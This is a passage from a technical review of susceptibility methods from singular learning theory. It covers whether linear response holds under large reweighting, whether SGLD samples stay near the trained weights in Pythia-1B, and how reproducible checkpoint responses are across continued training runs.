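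These changes were far too large for linear response to be reliable. The first-order formula required shifts about as large as the losses and gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, which Wang and colleagues handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They conclude that linear response supplied a useful direction, but that they established its usefulness at this strength by experiment and the theory does not guarantee it. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

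### Do the samples stay near the trained model?

Susceptibilities describe the trained model only if the sampled weights stay close to it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) checked this in Pythia-1B, using the same sampler to estimate learning coefficients. With standard settings, the samples moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards the trained weights w* was strong enough to prevent this, it overwhelmed the loss, and the samples no longer contained information about the data.

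The small transformer's settings suggest how this can happen. With γ = 300, a weight that has no effect on the loss fluctuates by about 1/√300, or 0.058, while GPT-2's weights had a typical size of 0.02 at the start of training.

Ji and colleagues instead restricted the draws to a region where predictions hardly changed. For the smallest draws, a quadratic approximation gave the average loss to within 0.04%. In such a region, first and second derivatives of the losses would be enough to calculate a susceptibility, just as the curvature of the loss gives the variance in the one-weight example. Sampling adds information only where the loss is not quadratic. Snikkers and colleagues constructed a small machine in which susceptibilities detect structure that second derivatives miss. The wandering samples in Pythia-1B may also be useful, because estimates from them, unlike any of the local measurements,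 tracked when the model learned to tell how far back the last unclosed bracket was.

### Reproducible responses and training states

A susceptibility is the predicted response of a distribution, whereas an actual network continues training along one path that depends on random choices such as data order. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible across continuations of training.

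Truong tested this with a different disturbance, in a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97. At each of 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs, he tripled the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, for 200 steps. He did this three times with different random batches and compared each result with an undisturbed copy that received the same batches. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response, and randomness in the continued training accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A checkpoint's response is therefore reproducible, but mainly over short periods.

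Truong then asked whether internal measurements could identify checkpoints in the same training state, meaning that they would respond alike. Fifteen measurements of the weights, internal representations and optimiser helped predict how responses would differ between checkpoints within a run. Using them to match checkpoints from different runs seemed to reduce the mismatch in responses by 16%. But when he took the part of the measurements that loss and weight size could not explain and shuffled it between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

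The experiment shows that information that predicts responses within one run may not identify equivalent states across runs. None of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility, so susceptibilities might still pass the same test. In the retraining experiments, the weights for reward models had similar effects across five random seeds, which is some evidence of reproducibility. But those models started training afresh on the new data, so the results provide little evidence about whether two half-trained networks with similar susceptibilities would respond alike to the same change.
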